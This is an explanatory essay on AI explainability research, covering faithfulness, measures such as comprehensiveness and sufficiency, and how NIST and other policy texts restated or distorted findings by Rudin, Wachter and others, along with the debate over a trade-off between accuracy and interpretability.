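# How claims about AI interpretability travel from research papers into policy

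## Explanation methods, faithfulness and the policy texts that cite them

Researchers in AI interpretability, which many of them call explainable AI or XAI, try to show people why an AI system produced a particular output, or how the system works in general. Their work is needed because a training procedure, rather than a person, sets the rules of a neural network. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples, and the finished numbers mean almost nothing to a person reading them. Once banks, hospitals and employers began to use such systems for decisions about people, the reasons for those decisions became a public concern. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) recount in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up a funding programme on the problem in 2016, the same year the European Union adopted the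 GDPR, its data protection law.

Since then, legislators, standards bodies and expert panels have added provisions on AI explanations to laws and guidance, relying on what researchers report about the methods. The wording of these texts does not always match what the researchers measured, and readers need to know what the methods are before they can see where the two differ.

### Five kinds of explanation

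An inherently interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can read the model itself. An example is a decision tree with two questions, which a lender could use to refuse anyone who has missed two payments in the past year and has debts above half of their income. A model is not interpretable just because its contents are visible. ISO and IEC, two international bodies for technical standards, note in a March 2025 draft specification on explainability that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible (ISO/IEC, 2025). Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody checks it. Researchers had applied the label to attention mechanisms, the parts of a language model that weigh the words of its input against one another, but later work cast doubt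 on whether the label was correct.

The other kinds deal with models that nobody can read directly. A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to an output, as when a spam filter highlights "prize" and "urgent" in a message. It is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a separate method produces it for an already trained model. LIME, a widely used method, builds a much simpler model that imitates the original on inputs close to a single case, then takes the scores from the simpler model. SHAP, another widely used method, estimates how much each input adds to the result when combined with different sets of the other inputs. Saliency maps colour the parts of an image that mattered most.

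A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision: "had your income been 3,000 euros higher, you would have received the loan." It gives the applicant something to act on but does not explain the rest of the model.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a language model writes before its answer. For example, a chatbot splitting a restaurant bill might write out the subtotal, the tip and the division before giving each person's share. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that researchers introduced the technique mainly to get better answers. People began to treat the text as an explanation only later. The model draws a text *r* given the input *x*, and then an answer *y* given both *x* and *r*. This order allows the text to influence the answer but does not guarantee that it does.

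Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal components do and how they combine. For example, a researcher might look for the part of a chatbot that responds to the idea of a cat, switch it off, and see whether the answers change.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations that people easily confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful.

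Suppose a bank's model rejects a woman with a two-year credit history because of her postcode, but the bank's explanation tool returns "short credit history". The explanation is plausible, because her credit history is short and lenders are known to care about that, so neither she nor the clerk sees any reason to doubt it. But it is unfaithful, because the model would still reject her if she had a ten-year history and would accept her if she had a different postcode. If she acts on the explanation, she will spend years building up a credit record that makes no difference. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, observe that without faithfulness a lender could also state an innocuous reason when the real basis for the refusal was a protected characteristic, such as race.

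Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model actually reached its prediction. The judge would have been more wary of an obviously bad explanation.

An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical tool that highlights random meaningful words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the nicer-looking highlights, so they would accept more of the right answers and reject more of the wrong ones. Their performance would improve even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A user study can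 therefore show that an explanation is useful without testing whether it is faithful. The same two researchers later argued, in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), that the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

Not every official text requires explanations to be faithful. In the ISO/IEC draft, an explanation can be either a "rationale", which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a "justification", which identifies causes relevant to the decision without assuming which causes affected it. As a "justification", "short credit history" could pass as an explanation of why the woman was refused.

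### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

An explanation of a model's output usually cannot be checked against the model's true reasons, because nobody has a list of them. Asking people to judge the explanation does not help, because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model would not need one. Comparing the explanation with the reasons that ought to count does not test its faithfulness either. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine an outcome in the world from those that influenced the model. Faithfulness concerns only the features that influenced the model, so if the model relies on a spurious pattern, a faithful explanation has to show that pattern.

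So researchers test indirectly, most often by changing the input. Write *s(x)* for the score the model gives to its decision on an applicant *x*, and let *R* be the reasons an explanation names. Two common measures are

- comprehensiveness: *s(x)* − *s(x without R)*, where a large drop counts in the explanation's favour;
- sufficiency: *s(x)* − *s(R alone)*, where a small drop counts in its favour.

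Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can disagree about how faithful an explanation is. Suppose a model refuses anyone with missed payments and anyone with high debts, and it refuses an applicant who has both with a score of 0.95. The explanation names only the missed payments. If they are removed, the score falls slightly, say to 0.94, because the debts are still there. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.01, which is bad because removing the features that matter should lower the score a lot. If only the missed payments are kept, the score is again 0.94, so sufficiency is also 0.01, which is good because those features alone nearly reproduce the original score. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these two measures, and a third that compares the score changes predicted by an attribution with the actual changes, can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others.

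Shanklin and colleagues also work through a credit case where the choice of method matters to the applicant. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo had proposed using a method related to SHAP to select the reasons given for a refusal. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points each to the short history and the heavy use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. If the credit-use figure was a clerical error, the notice gives the applicant no reason to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not conclude that the method is wrong. Measuring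 each factor separately can also miss reasons, because when either of two problems is enough for a penalty, fixing one changes nothing and neither is counted as a cause.

Other tests change the model. If researchers alter how a model decides and the explanation stays the same, the explanation was probably unfaithful. In a variant, researchers delete the supposedly important features, retrain the model and check how much worse it performs. A third kind of test compares two models that make identical decisions, and an explanation method does badly if it explains them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg say this last idea assumes that models with the same outputs reason in the same way. That is doubtful, since two loan officers can approve the same people for different reasons.

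Sun describes another problem with the input tests. Deleting words can produce text unlike anything in the model's training data, so a change in the score may reflect the oddity of the text rather than the importance of the word. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues avoid this problem by building artificial data, which gives the cleanest evidence but is the least realistic. They extend an earlier method that used computer-generated pictures of birds, in which researchers can remove the wings without leaving a hole and record how the output changes. They tested nine common explanation methods on simple images, tables and time series for which the right answer was known by design, and found significant limitations.

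*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review, found 362 papers that proposed a new metric for explanations or a variant of an old one. Shanklin and colleagues think searching will never find a single correct metric, because "accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify what someone should conclude from an explanation, and only the explanation's use can settle that. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no question. Every explanation simplifies, so they call a strictly faithful one a "unicorn" and would ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. The claim "this method is faithful" is therefore almost impossible to check unless it comes with a test and a task, and policy texts seldom have room for either.

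### Two words without agreed meanings

Jacovi and Goldberg use "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably. In *Explainability in AI Policies*, a survey of EU, US and UK policy documents, Nannini, Balayn and Smith (2023) report that the people who write AI standards have no consensus on either word. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes the two by audience, with explainability for ordinary people and interpretability especially for scientists.

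NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws the line elsewhere. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its risk framework, explainability refers to a representation of a system's mechanisms and answers the question "how", while interpretability refers to the meaning of the output in light of the system's purpose and answers "why". Afroogh and colleagues have it nearly the other way round. For them an attempt at interpretation looks inside the model, and an attempt at explanation makes its decisions understandable to end users. A team that takes a language model apart is thus working on interpretability in their vocabulary and on explainability in NIST's. NIST's own usage has moved too. In a draft taxonomy, NIST (2021) had put both words under the heading of how people perceive a system, with explainability meaning that they can easily understand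 its operations. (For faithfulness NIST has a term of its own, "explanation accuracy".)

In their finished specification, ISO/IEC (2025) concede "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and adopt "explainability" as an umbrella term. An official can therefore copy a researcher's sentence word for word and still change its meaning.

### What counts as policy literature, and whom it binds

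The policy literature on AI includes laws, official guidance, standards, risk frameworks, government strategies and expert reports written for policymakers. Nannini and colleagues sort such documents into communications, reports, regulations and standards, and only the regulations are legally binding. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) distinguish between two kinds of EU law. A regulation, such as the GDPR or the AI Act, applies directly in every member state, whereas a directive requires member states to pass their own laws. In the United States, they found one binding rule on explainability, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned explainability once and did not bind the companies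 that deploy AI.

An agency can withdraw guidance on how it interprets a law without changing the law. In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that lenders who use complex algorithms must, like other lenders, give applicants accurate reasons. The bureau withdrew the circular in 2025, but Shanklin and colleagues note that the duty did not change.

Standards and risk frameworks are voluntary, but they matter because companies turn to them when a law is vague. ISO/IEC, for example, offer their catalogue of methods as approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulation. These documents also change. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is being revised, partly because the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 ordered changes to it. Expert reports are not binding either. The best known is *International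 AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes it as a synthesis of scientific evidence that makes no specific policy recommendations, so its influence depends on what officials take from it.

### Comparing a claim with its source

Three questions, put first to a source and then to the text that cites it, bring out most of the differences between them.

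A claim's *scope* is the range of models, data and users it covers. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues found limitations in nine methods on artificial data, so a guideline that cited them as evidence that all explanations are unreliable would widen the scope of their claim.

*Strength* is the difference between claiming that the method may work, that it can work and that it does work. ISO/IEC write that explainability "can help" users decide how far to rely on a system, which is a weaker claim than that it ensures they rely on it appropriately.

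*Basis* is whether the claim rests on a measurement, an aim or an opinion. Jacovi and Goldberg call their paper an opinion piece. Their argument that people cannot judge faithfulness is good, but no experiment supports it, and a text that presented it as a finding would overstate its basis.

A change in any of the three is drift. Drift can make a method sound more capable or better proven than its source showed, which is overstatement, or it can make a solid result sound tentative.

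*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) quotes NIST's definitions of explainability and interpretability correctly, then adds that the two jointly "define the perceived trustworthiness of autonomous systems". NIST says that together they help people to "gain deeper insights into the functionality and trustworthiness of the system". The Singapore text strengthens the claim from helping people gain insight to defining perceived trustworthiness, and changes its scope from AI systems in general to autonomous ones. It also leaves out part of the claim's basis, since NIST presents the link between understanding a system and perceiving it as risky as an "underlying assumption" and the Singapore text drops that label.

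## How a finding changes on its way into a policy document

The sentence in the Singapore text is a single case. Two reviews cover more broadly how officials write about explanations, and successive versions of one NIST report show how particular sentences changed.

### Two reviews of the policy texts

Nannini and colleagues searched official EU, US and UK websites for documents from 2018 onwards about explaining AI systems. Their appendix lists 32 communications, reports and regulations, and a second table lists work on standards. The EU documents include the GDPR, drafts of the AI Act and 2019 ethics guidelines from the European Commission's expert advisory group. The US documents include a 2019 presidential order on AI, the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* and several NIST reports. The most detailed British text is a 2020 guide to explaining AI decisions, which the data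 protection regulator wrote with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research institute.

The three researchers first did a thematic analysis, noting how each document treats explainability and related ideas such as transparency, and comparing the jurisdictions. They then did a gap analysis, looking up research on the same themes and recording where the documents did not match it.

Nannini and colleagues found that officials mostly work with coarse notions of explanation. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI, for example, mentioned explainability only once, in connection with deep learning. Officials who ask for explanations often don't specify who should receive them or for what purpose, although a developer hunting for a bug and a person refused a loan need different things. They also take little account of known weaknesses. Researchers had already reported that explanations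 often don't accurately reflect how a model works, that small changes to the input can alter them, and that people accept an explanation more readily when it fits what they already believe. Nannini and colleagues worry that vague wording lets a company choose whichever explanation makes its system look best.

The review covers only public bodies in three jurisdictions, and many of the documents it examined, including the AI Act, were drafts that have since changed. Nannini and colleagues do not count how many documents share each gap, and they compared the documents with the research literature as a whole rather than with the papers each document cites. They can therefore show that a warning is missing from a policy text, but not whether the drafters never saw it, saw it and left it out, or copied from a source that had already left it out.

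The review by Nannini and colleagues also contains a small error. NIST published two reports on explanations in 2021. NISTIR 8367, from April, is about the psychology of explanation, and NISTIR 8312, from September, is *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. The review's main text swaps their numbers and citations, so a reader who looks up the principles finds the psychology report. A table in the appendix has them right, and the error doesn't affect the review's argument.

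Sloane and Wüllhorst (2025), in *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, looked at laws and bills instead. They gathered 129 AI regulations from Europe, the United States and Canada, dating from July 2016 to October 2023, and coded every requirement to make information available about how a system functions or how people use it. They found 157 such requirements, which they sorted into six groups:

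| Requirement | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|
| Assessments of a system's risks and effects | 35% |
| Disclosures, usually that an AI system is in use | 27% |
| Audits | 16% |
| Inventories of the systems an organisation uses | 13% |
| Human supervision or intervention | 8% |
| Red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail | 1% |

Of the 129 regulations, 48 contained no transparency requirement at all.

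None of the six groups covers explaining a decision to the person it affects. This may be partly because Sloane and Wüllhorst left out general laws that do not explicitly address AI, such as data protection acts, and some of the best-known duties to explain are in such laws. Their sample is also 90% American, and 55% of the regulations were inactive or not yet enacted. Still, a bill that requires a company to disclose that it uses a chatbot does not depend on whether LIME is faithful. Research on explanation methods is more useful to people who write guidance and technical reports, such as NIST's *Four Principles*.

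### A draft, a comment and a final version

NIST released the draft of its *Four Principles* in August 2020, describing it as a way to stimulate a conversation about what people should expect of machines that make decisions, and accepted public comments until 15 October. The final version, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), proposes that an explainable system should give evidence or reasons for what it does, that its audience should be able to understand them, and that they should be accurate. The system should also operate only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output. The document also reviews the research, so it often has to sum up another person's argument in two or three sentences.

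The NIST team wrote in its draft that Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had claimed in papers written alone and with a co-author named Radin that deep neural networks "are inherently black-boxes and should be avoided for high-stakes decisions". A black box is a model that people cannot understand, because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin (2020) replied that this was "absolutely NOT what these papers say" in a five-page form that quoted the draft and proposed changes.

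Rudin's own paper mostly supports her account. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she wrote that deep learning models "tend to be" black boxes. She added that even in computer vision, where deep networks have a large advantage, researchers can build some forms of interpretability into them without losing accuracy. The NIST team had presented the tendency as an inherent property and left out the exception.

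Rudin offered three sentences as a replacement. NIST took the first almost word for word, that nobody should assume a model must give up interpretability to reach the best accuracy. It left out the second, which pointed to interpretable deep networks for computer vision. In the third, Rudin wrote that one should never accept a black box for high-stakes decisions, "even with explanations", unless somebody can prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. NIST kept the condition but softened "never accept" to "avoid" and cut "even with explanations", which expresses the main argument of Rudin's paper *Stop Explaining*. The final text no longer contains the false statement about deep networks, but it doesn't include Rudin's view of them either.

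The comment's version of Rudin's replacement also differs from her paper. In the paper, she asks readers to consider "a possible mandate" that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same performance exists. She warns that applying this mandate too broadly could discourage companies from useful work. She also describes a weaker rule that would only require organisations introducing black boxes to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. In the comment, the possible mandate has become a firm condition with a different burden of proof.

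Suppose a hospital wants to use a black-box model to predict which patients will get worse, and nobody has tried to build a readable one. Under the paper's mandate, the hospital is at fault only if an equally good readable model exists. Under the wording NIST adopted, it should avoid the black box until somebody proves that no such model exists, which is close to impossible. Rudin's comment also summarized her essay with Radin, so the stricter condition may come from that essay, but NIST attributed it only to the 2018 paper.

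NIST handled other passages in the draft less consistently.

| Passage | Draft, August 2020 | Change requested | Final, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name for models that people can read | "Self-explainable models" | "Interpretable models", the established term | "Self-interpretable models" |
| A survey by Gilpin and colleagues | Its position resembles Rudin's | Remove the survey | The survey stays, the comparison with Rudin goes |
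| A paper by Lakkaraju and Rudin | It makes decision lists more accurate | Reword, because the paper is about the costs of decisions | Decision lists still appear among models with improved accuracy |
| The accuracy trade-off | Rudin's "belief" that there is none for high-stakes decisions | "Evidence" that there is none | Rudin is "arguing" that there is not necessarily one |
| SHAP | A global method | None on this point | A local method |
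| LIME | No warning | Add a warning | No warning |

The oddest entry is the one on decision lists, which are models made of if-then rules in a fixed order. One of the two people who wrote the paper had told NIST that it did not argue for better predictions. Phillips and colleagues still named decision lists first among models that improve on the accuracy of basic ones, apparently citing the same paper.

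NIST's final wording on the trade-off is better than either alternative. "Belief" understated the basis of Rudin's claim, because she reports comparisons between actual models. Her proposed replacement, evidence that "no such tradeoff exists", would have overstated the claim's scope, because she allows in her paper that some applications may need a black box and says only that she has not come across such an application. "Not necessarily" keeps that reservation, though "arguing" still doesn't show that she had data. NIST also dropped her point that explanations of black boxes are unfaithful when it revised the sentence.

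Moving SHAP from the global to the local explanations corrected a plain mistake. A global explanation describes a whole model, while a local one describes a single decision or a small group of them. SHAP is local because it scores the inputs to one decision at a time. An official who relied on the draft might have taken one applicant's scores for a description of how the bank treats everybody. Rudin commented on SHAP only to suggest an older measure of importance, so somebody else must have noticed the error.

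People who send in comments have interests of their own. Rudin asked NIST to delete a competing paper on decision trees because its code was not public and nobody could reproduce its results, and she recommended CORELS, an algorithm her own group works on. Her reasons may be good, but accepting every request would have biased the review towards one school.

### The request for a warning about LIME

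Rudin wanted NIST to caution readers about LIME and every other method that explains one model by building a second model to imitate it. She would call the second model an approximation and not an explanation. Her example was COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at the American news organisation ProPublica had built a linear model that imitated COMPAS. Their model depended on race even when they accounted for age and criminal history, and they concluded that COMPAS did too.

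But COMPAS appears to be nonlinear. If its risk score falls steeply with age among young defendants and slowly among older ones, a straight line cannot fit it. Because race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a linear model imitating COMPAS can use race to make up for some of the poor fit. The imitation may then depend on race even if COMPAS does not. Rudin's objection concerns only what anyone can infer from the imitation, and leaves open whether COMPAS treats Black defendants unfairly.

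Phillips and colleagues come close to a warning several times. They introduce LIME by describing how it works, without mentioning any drawbacks. In a section on risk, they say that an inaccurate explanation of a reoffending score could cause a miscarriage of justice, but do not connect this with any method. In section 6.3, they cite Lakkaraju and Bastani's observation that an explanation can mimic a model's predictions and still mislead people, which is very nearly Rudin's point.

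That section, however, is about attacks. It describes how a dishonest developer can manipulate LIME's explanations by making a model behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME uses. The imitation of COMPAS could go wrong without anyone cheating, but a reader of the section could easily conclude that honest developers have nothing to worry about. The section also cannot be a response to Rudin, because nearly all of it was already in the draft, and NIST added only one sentence, about saliency maps.

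Section 7.2 is also unhelpful because Phillips and colleagues list about ten ways researchers have tested explanation accuracy, such as deleting the pixels an explanation marked as important, but do not report how the explanation methods performed. An official who wants to know whether a method passed learns only that tests exist, and may find that reassuring. NIST did not grant the request.

### A sentence that nobody corrected

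Rudin does not mention the passage on counterfactual explanations in her form, and the passage's main sentence is the same in the draft and the final text. According to Phillips and colleagues, Wachter and her co-authors "argue that explanations do need to meet the explanation accuracy property" and claim that counterfactual explanations are sufficient.

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) name three things an explanation can do for the person affected by a decision: help her understand it, give her grounds to contest it, and show her what to change to get a different result. They argue that none of these requires explaining the system's internal logic.

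NIST's sentence probably lacks a "not". The passage makes sense if it means that explanations do *not* need explanation accuracy, because counterfactuals are enough. A few lines later, Phillips and colleagues add that counterfactuals do not necessarily reveal a system's inner workings, which fits the corrected version much better than the printed one.

Even the corrected sentence would be too simple. A counterfactual makes a claim about the model that anybody who can run the model can check. If a bank tells a woman that an income of £45,000 would have got her the loan, and her application would still fail at that income, the explanation is false. Wachter and colleagues accept that an explanation may be incomplete, but not that it may be false. They also point out that a counterfactual that leaves somebody's race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, although one that changes it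 does show that the decision depended on race. They suggest giving people several counterfactuals, and they call for more research before anyone relies on the method for images. NIST's "sufficient" leaves out both these limits and the purposes the explanations were meant to serve.

Phillips and colleagues cite the same paper again among the tests of explanation accuracy, on the grounds that its authors tested how far each counterfactual lay from the original data point. But in the paper this distance is part of the method that produces the explanation. Write *s(x)* for the model's score, as before, and *t* for the score the person would like to have. To find a counterfactual *x′* for a person *x*, Wachter and colleagues search for the input that makes

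λ(*s(x′)* − *t*)² + *d(x, x′)*

as small as possible. The first term penalises missing the desired score, *d* is the distance from the person's real data, and λ is a weight that the researchers raise until the score comes close enough to *t*. A short distance therefore shows that the search has worked.

A counterfactual can be close to the original data by the chosen measure of distance and still be unrealistic. Wachter and colleagues tried the method on data about law students. The students in their examples had grade averages between 2.4 and 3.7, but with a simple squared distance, the search returned one counterfactual student with an average of −1.6 and another with 8.4. The averages became realistic once the researchers adjusted the distance for how much each variable normally varies. Because researchers choose how to measure the distance, an official who treats it as a test of accuracy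 is mistaken.

### Explanation accuracy in the principles and in the risk framework

NIST also changed its own principle. The draft required an explanation to correctly reflect the system's process for generating the output. This is faithfulness, and Phillips and colleagues still describe the principle this way in their abstract. In the principle itself, they now ask that an explanation correctly reflect the reason for the output "and/or" accurately reflect the system's process. They define "process" broadly, to include the system's design, its documentation and information about the data behind it.

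With the "or", the bank that refused the woman over her postcode could meet NIST's principle by telling her truthfully where its data came from and how it built the model, without saying why it refused her. Explanation accuracy in the final text is therefore wider than faithfulness. The change also affects the sentence about Wachter and her co-authors, which uses the term and is worded the same in both versions. A counterfactual would probably have failed the draft principle, since it does not describe the process, but it arguably meets the final one because it gives a reason for the output.

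NIST carried little of this into its *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023. Nannini and colleagues found that NIST lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and refers readers to the 2021 reports. NIST also distinguished between the two terms, as David Broniatowski had recommended in the psychology report. But the framework doesn't describe explanation methods in detail or set specific requirements for particular users or settings. Its guidance to organisations covers explainability under an item called Measure 2.9. Nannini and colleagues see this as a narrowing, because the earlier reports treated explanation as a matter of design, while the framework deals with it only when an organisation evaluates its system.

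The requirement for accuracy is also harder to find. The framework defines explainability as a representation of a system's mechanisms, and a representation can be wrong. A company that reads only the definition could call its system explainable because it offers some account of how the system works. The company would have to follow the reference back to the *Four Principles* to learn that the account should also be correct.

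A disagreement among researchers also became less visible along the same path. In 2021 Phillips and colleagues reported that some sources describe a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability and that Rudin disputes it. Nannini and colleagues say the framework lists the pair among examples of trade-offs. They also write that a trade-off between explainability and properties such as accuracy is "now well understood", and that NIST has reported it too. They call the trade-off complex and dependent on context, but someone who read only their article would not guess that NIST had once presented its existence as an open question.

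### Four ways in which claims change

Most of these changes are small, and some of them recur often enough to look for in other texts.

- A claim loses its scope when a writer drops the cases it was about. Rudin makes her strongest claim about accuracy for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of past arrests. She asked NIST to separate such problems from computer vision. Phillips and colleagues write that interpretable models work without a loss of accuracy "in many cases", and a hospital cannot tell from this whether X-ray images are among them.
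- An aim can turn into an ability. The principles are in the present tense, as in "A system provides explanations that are understandable to the intended consumer(s)." Phillips and colleagues introduce them with "we propose", and they say that researchers are still developing measures of explanation accuracy. Anybody who quotes a principle without that introduction makes it sound like a report of what systems already do.
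- A writer may cite a survey or another secondary work in place of the study. In their paragraph on Wachter and her co-authors, Phillips and colleagues take the definition of a counterfactual explanation from a different publication, which describes it as the smallest change that alters the prediction. Wachter and colleagues warn that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one, because it may involve something that the person cannot alter.
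- One kind of explanation can stand for all of them. NIST's definition is deliberately broad, and Phillips and colleagues count a tornado warning, and even a siren with a particular pitch, as explanations. People may respond very well to a siren. That is no evidence that a radiologist can make sense of a saliency map, but a sentence such as "explanations help users respond appropriately" covers both.

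A change in the meaning of "explanation" is difficult to catch by comparing wording, because the source and the policy text can both use the word. A reader has to check what the researchers showed to people.

### How papers reach the people who write policy

Researchers sometimes help write the policy documents that draw on their research. Broniatowski wrote the psychology report for NIST and co-wrote the *Four Principles*, which cites his work. NIST's risk framework refers readers to both reports. The Alan Turing Institute similarly helped write the British guide. Such experts are less likely to misread a paper in their own field, but an official who finds the same distinction in all three NIST publications should not count them as independent confirmations.

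Public consultations let outside researchers comment on a draft, and they work best when the researcher whose paper is cited takes part. Rudin corrected the passage on her own work. The sentence on counterfactuals a few paragraphs away, which reverses its source's claim, remained after a public consultation and a year of revision. Sloane and Wüllhorst observe that researchers who study the social effects of AI, especially those outside company laboratories, do not always follow the debate on regulation. If they miss a consultation, a mistake about their work can easily go uncorrected.

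Surveys are a third route. Phillips and colleagues take their division of explanation methods from earlier publications and refer readers to several surveys for the methods they leave out. This is sensible in a 43-page report, but it means a survey's choice of papers shapes what officials read. Rudin asked NIST to remove the survey by Gilpin and colleagues because, in her view, it covered only a biased selection of recent work.

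Legislators also copy from one another. Sloane and Wüllhorst found that local AI regulations in the United States often share requirements, sometimes verbatim. Oakland, Berkeley, Davis and Santa Clara County in California, for example, all require a policy on the use of surveillance technology and an annual report. Copying saves a small council a lot of work, but it would also spread a mistaken summary of a paper, and the next drafter would find several texts that seemed to confirm it.

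## The claim that accuracy must be traded for interpretability

Writers on AI have long repeated that the most accurate models are the hardest to understand, so anyone who wants a model they can understand must accept more mistakes. In *Stop Explaining*, Rudin wrote that every recent review article she knew of implied that this trade-off generally occurs. She called the idea a "blind belief" and illustrated it with a chart from DARPA.

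### A chart without numbers

DARPA included the chart in its August 2016 call for proposals for the explainable AI programme. Gunning's slides about the programme, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), show a version of it. The vertical axis is learning performance, such as the accuracy of predictions, and the horizontal axis is explainability. Deep learning is at the top left, where performance is high and explainability low. Decision trees are at the bottom right, and methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, lie in between. Neither axis has units, and Gunning labels the horizontal one "notional", meaning the positions are illustrative.

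In their 2019 article *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha write that there "seems to be an inherent tension" between performance and explainability, but they cite no measurements to support this. They call their graph notional in the text but not in the figure or its caption, so anyone who copies only the figure into a report omits the warning.

DARPA set out to avoid the trade-off. Its stated aim was to make models more explainable "while maintaining a high level of learning performance". From May 2017 it paid eleven teams to try, some by altering deep networks, some by building readable models and some by imitating a black box with a simpler model. (Rudin lists DARPA among her funders.) The chart showed the research programme's starting assumption, and a writer who cites it as evidence of a trade-off presents that assumption as a finding.

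### Rudin's objections

Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on data. She also doubted that anyone could make a fair version from data, since it would mean comparing, say, a 1984 decision tree algorithm with a 2018 deep learning model. And the chart seems to show several algorithms applied to one fixed dataset, which is not how people work on real problems. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms she tried differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models and correcting the errors they found in the data.

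Rudin claims in the paper that a trade-off is not *necessary*. For structured data with meaningful features, she wrote, there is "often no significant difference in performance" between complex and simple models after preprocessing. In a 2021 set of slides, *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, she put it more strongly, writing that for tabular data "most machine learning methods are equally accurate, including sparse models", without the "often" or the mention of preprocessing.

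The slides include a comparison of models from a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO. The data covered about 10,000 loan applicants, with 23 facts about each. The most accurate black box, a set of boosted decision trees, was right 73% of the time. Rudin's team entered an additive model, which computes ten subscores and combines them into a final score, and it was right 73.8% of the time. AUC measures how well a model ranks risky applicants above safe ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The additive model had an AUC of 0.806, and the best black box had 0.80.

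A difference of 0.8 points among 10,000 applicants could easily be due to chance, so the readable model performed comparably but was not clearly better. Simplicity did not guarantee good performance, since IBM's entry, which used only six questions, reached 71.8% accuracy and an AUC of just 0.62.

Rudin's own methods even put a price on simplicity. CORELS, the rule-list algorithm from her group, searches for the model that makes

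(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

as small as possible. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule lowers the error by at least one percentage point. So Rudin does not deny that shortening a model can cost accuracy. She expects the cost to be close to zero, on many datasets, for a model that is still short enough to read.

Her argument uses what she calls the Rashomon set, the set of all models whose error is within some margin of a very good model's. In the FICO data, boosted trees were wrong 27% of the time. With a margin of one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 28% of the time, which includes the additive model (26.2%) and narrowly excludes IBM's (28.2%). Rudin argues that if many different models fall inside the margin, at least one of them is probably readable. She presents this as a theory and says she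 suspects that large Rashomon sets are common.

### The 2023 reply

In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) find Rudin's account of the trade-off incomplete, though they do not directly dispute her conclusion that high-stakes decisions call for readable models. They think some subjects contain "hidden patterns", combinations of inputs too numerous or intricate for anyone to write down. Engineers spent decades designing features by hand for image recognition and language, but the results were poor until deep networks learned their own features. If a simple model could have exploited the same patterns, somebody would probably have found it.

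Crook and colleagues also object that nobody has shown that Rashomon sets are usually large, or that large ones contain readable models. A decision tree with thousands of branches belongs to a readable family of models, but no person can read it. And even if a good readable model exists, finding it may take too long. They are partly arguing against a stronger claim than Rudin made. They fault her for giving no reason to expect readable models "in every domain", but she wrote that such models *often* exist.

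More usefully, Crook and colleagues add time as a third factor, alongside accuracy and interpretability. Rudin compares a readable model that experts may spend months on with a black box explained using an off-the-shelf tool. Crook and colleagues want both sides to have the same resources, including time to work out how the black box works. Their chart of the three-way trade-off, like DARPA's chart, isn't based on data, though its caption does call it "idealized".

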